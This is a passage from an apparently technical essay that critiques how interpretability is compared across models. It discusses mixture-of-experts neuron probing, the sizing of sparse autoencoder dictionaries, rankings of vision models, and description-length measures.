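The same concern applies to a larger comparison. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. For each concept, they trained a classifier on only the k neurons that best separated examples from non-examples. With k = 1, classifiers often scored almost perfectly using neurons in experts, but did much worse using neurons in dense models. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

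A comparison of two models of similar total size is a good answer to the objection that mixtures of experts simply have more parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, yet it clearly beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its parameters on every token.

But the classifier for an expert saw only the tokens sent to that expert, and the researchers reported the best expert in the best layer. A dense layer's tokens are not sorted this way, and the layer offers only one candidate, while a mixture-of-experts layer may offer over a hundred. The number of candidates also makes it hard to interpret the researchers' finding that the advantage grows as routing gets sparser. Mixtral-8x7B has 8 experts per layer and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, so the sparser model also has more experts to choose from.

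Routing is part of the network, so it is fair to credit the network for it. But to show that the neurons themselves are cleaner, researchers should also sort the dense model's tokens into the same number of clusters and pick the best one.

### Fixed and scaled dictionaries

An analyst who compares models using SAEs has to decide whether to give larger models larger dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses 16,384 latents for Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their residual streams have 1,152, 3,840 and 5,376 dimensions, so the smallest model gets about 14 latents per dimension and the largest about 3. Keeping the ratio at 14 would require about 76,000 latents for the largest model. Paulo and Belrose instead kept the ratio constant, at 36, when they compared the stability of SAEs on different models.

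A third option is to match the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. The error also falls more slowly for larger models as the dictionary grows.

None of these rules is neutral. A fixed dictionary size may give a coarser description of the larger model. A fixed ratio assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, although under superposition it could grow much faster. Matching the error gives the larger model more latents, and dictionary size affects the scores. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability scores generally rose, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

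Suppose the larger of two models has a dictionary that is too small for it. If the trends in *SAEBench* carry over, its descriptions will score lower than they would with a larger dictionary, but it will also show less absorption. The larger model could then score worse on one measure and better on the other, even if the two models were equally interpretable by any standard we cared about. The analyst also chooses how much to train each dictionary. All the SAEs in the benchmark were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones used more computing power. With equal computing power, the larger ones would have been trained on less text.

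A study that doesn't rank models has less to show. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* claims only that the same pattern of results appears at all three sizes of Gemma 3. It also varies the dictionary size on the largest model and finds that the pattern holds. A ranking of models would have to pass this kind of check too.

### Two rankings of vision models

Researchers tried to rank vision models by interpretability before most of these problems were well known. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used human participants to test 767 units from nine models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activated it more. The score was the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would give 50%.

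The nine models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of 1 million to 400 million images. With natural images as examples, all the models scored about 80%, and neither more parameters nor more training images raised the score. GoogLeNet, the oldest model, did at least as well as the newer designs.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced human participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. Its scores had a correlation with the human scores of 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

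Cammarata found a modernized version of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, far more legible than the original, which is nearly the opposite ranking. Several differences in method could explain this. The 2023 study assumed that features line up with single units, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, but it defined "unit" differently across models. For GoogLeNet, they sampled only from the last layers of its main blocks. For other convolutional networks, they also included normalization layers and the outputs of skip connections. The 2024 study found that normalization layers score lower than convolutional ones, so this choice may have raised GoogLeNet's ranking in 2023.

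The task also favours simple units. Zimmermann and colleagues followed one network through training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suspect that early units detect easily recognized colours and simple shapes, and that more complex units later replace them. If so, a high average may mean that a network computes simpler things. Cammarata's small networks raise a similar problem because they were legible but had coarser concepts than the large ones.

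The 2023 scores also depended on using the most extreme images. When the researchers repeated the test on two models with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, performance dropped sharply. Scale made no difference on the easiest version of this task, but that doesn't establish that large and small vision models are equally interpretable.

### Measures that depend less on one decomposition

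Researchers could try to avoid these choices by measuring something that different decompositions share. One candidate is the subspaces that recur across SAE training runs, which stay much the same even when individual latents change. But the raw overlap between subspaces can't be compared between models. Two random subspaces with 475 dimensions each overlap by about 475/768 ≈ 62% in GPT-2's residual stream, but by only 12% in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. An analyst can correct for chance, but still has to decide how many dimensions to include in the subspace, and including many makes any two runs look similar.

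The share of latents that recur is simpler to compute, but it also depends on the dictionary size and the length of training. Paulo and Belrose found a lower share on Llama 3 8B than on smaller models, even at the same ratio of latents to dimensions, but the Llama dictionary was still larger, so the difference may not come from the model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a large improvement in stability, though stability remains far from perfect. The paper attributes this mostly to the optimization, but also considers that its SAEs may be too small and suggests a larger study across model sizes. Until researchers can separate these causes, a low share may only mean that the SAE was harder to train.

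*Superposition as Lossy Compression* proposes counting "effective features" instead of latents. Let $p_i$ be latent i's share of the total activation over many inputs. The count is

$$F = e^{H}$$

where H is the entropy of these shares, calculated in the same way as for tokens.

Four latents with equal shares give an effective number F of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Rare latents therefore add little to F. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but the effective number was 5,600.

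The measure works well in toy models, where counts from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the networks' weights. But splitting still affects it. If each of four equal latents splits into two equal halves, F doubles from 4 to 8. The analyst still has to choose the SAE's size and sparsity penalty. The paper recommends comparing networks only under identical settings, but for networks of different widths, "identical" could mean the same number of latents or the same number per dimension. The analyst also has to choose between F and F divided by the number of neurons, which is again the choice between number and share.

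Description length is the most promising of these measures, in my view, because it makes decompositions compete on a common scale. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, ask how many bits it takes to send a layer's activations to someone else with a fixed error. If an SAE has D latents, of which L are active on a token, and each active value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

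$$L\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify an active latent. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula gives only about 2,006, since naming the passage takes 1,999 bits and its value takes 7. Even 2,006 bits is more than the SAE needs, although the SAE's description is lossy and explains only 93% of the variance.

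Splitting latents into more specific ones improves sparsity but doesn't always shorten the description. Suppose "French" and "dog" are independent and each is present in 10% of texts. Sending two latents takes 0.94 bits per text on average, and adding a third for "French text that mentions a dog" raises this to 0.95. On handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same error and found that the one with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had latents that looked like small fragments.

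But the result depends on the code. In the nested layer, 20% of texts are French without a dog, 5% are French with a dog and the rest are neither. If the code treats latents as independent, "French" and "dog" take 1.10 bits per text, while the split pair, "French without a dog" and "French with a dog", takes 1.01. If the code sends the dog latent only when the French latent is active, "French" and "dog" take 0.99 bits, less than the split pair. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest decoders with such a tree structure, so the choice of decoder can determine which features look right.

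The precision used to encode each value can also change which of two dictionaries has the shorter description. For example, a hypothetical SAE with a million latents, 50 of them active, might match the GPT-2 SAE's error. At 7 bits per value, this larger SAE has the shorter description, at 1,347 bits. At 2 bits per value, the GPT-2 SAE's description is shorter, at 1,080 bits against 1,097.

Analysts must also decide whether to penalize a decomposition for the size of its dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly ignore this penalty, because it becomes negligible when spread over enough text. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) instead uses an objective that adds a penalty for each dictionary entry in use.

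To compare two models by description length, the analyst also has to fix the allowed error, measured either in the activations or as a rise in the model's loss. The rise in loss depends on how much the model uses each part of its activations. The analyst can report the result as bits per token or as a percentage of the bits needed to send every coordinate, which is 26% for the GPT-2 SAE. A larger model could take more bits per token but a smaller percentage, just as the largest Gemma 3 model needs more neurons but a smaller share of its total.
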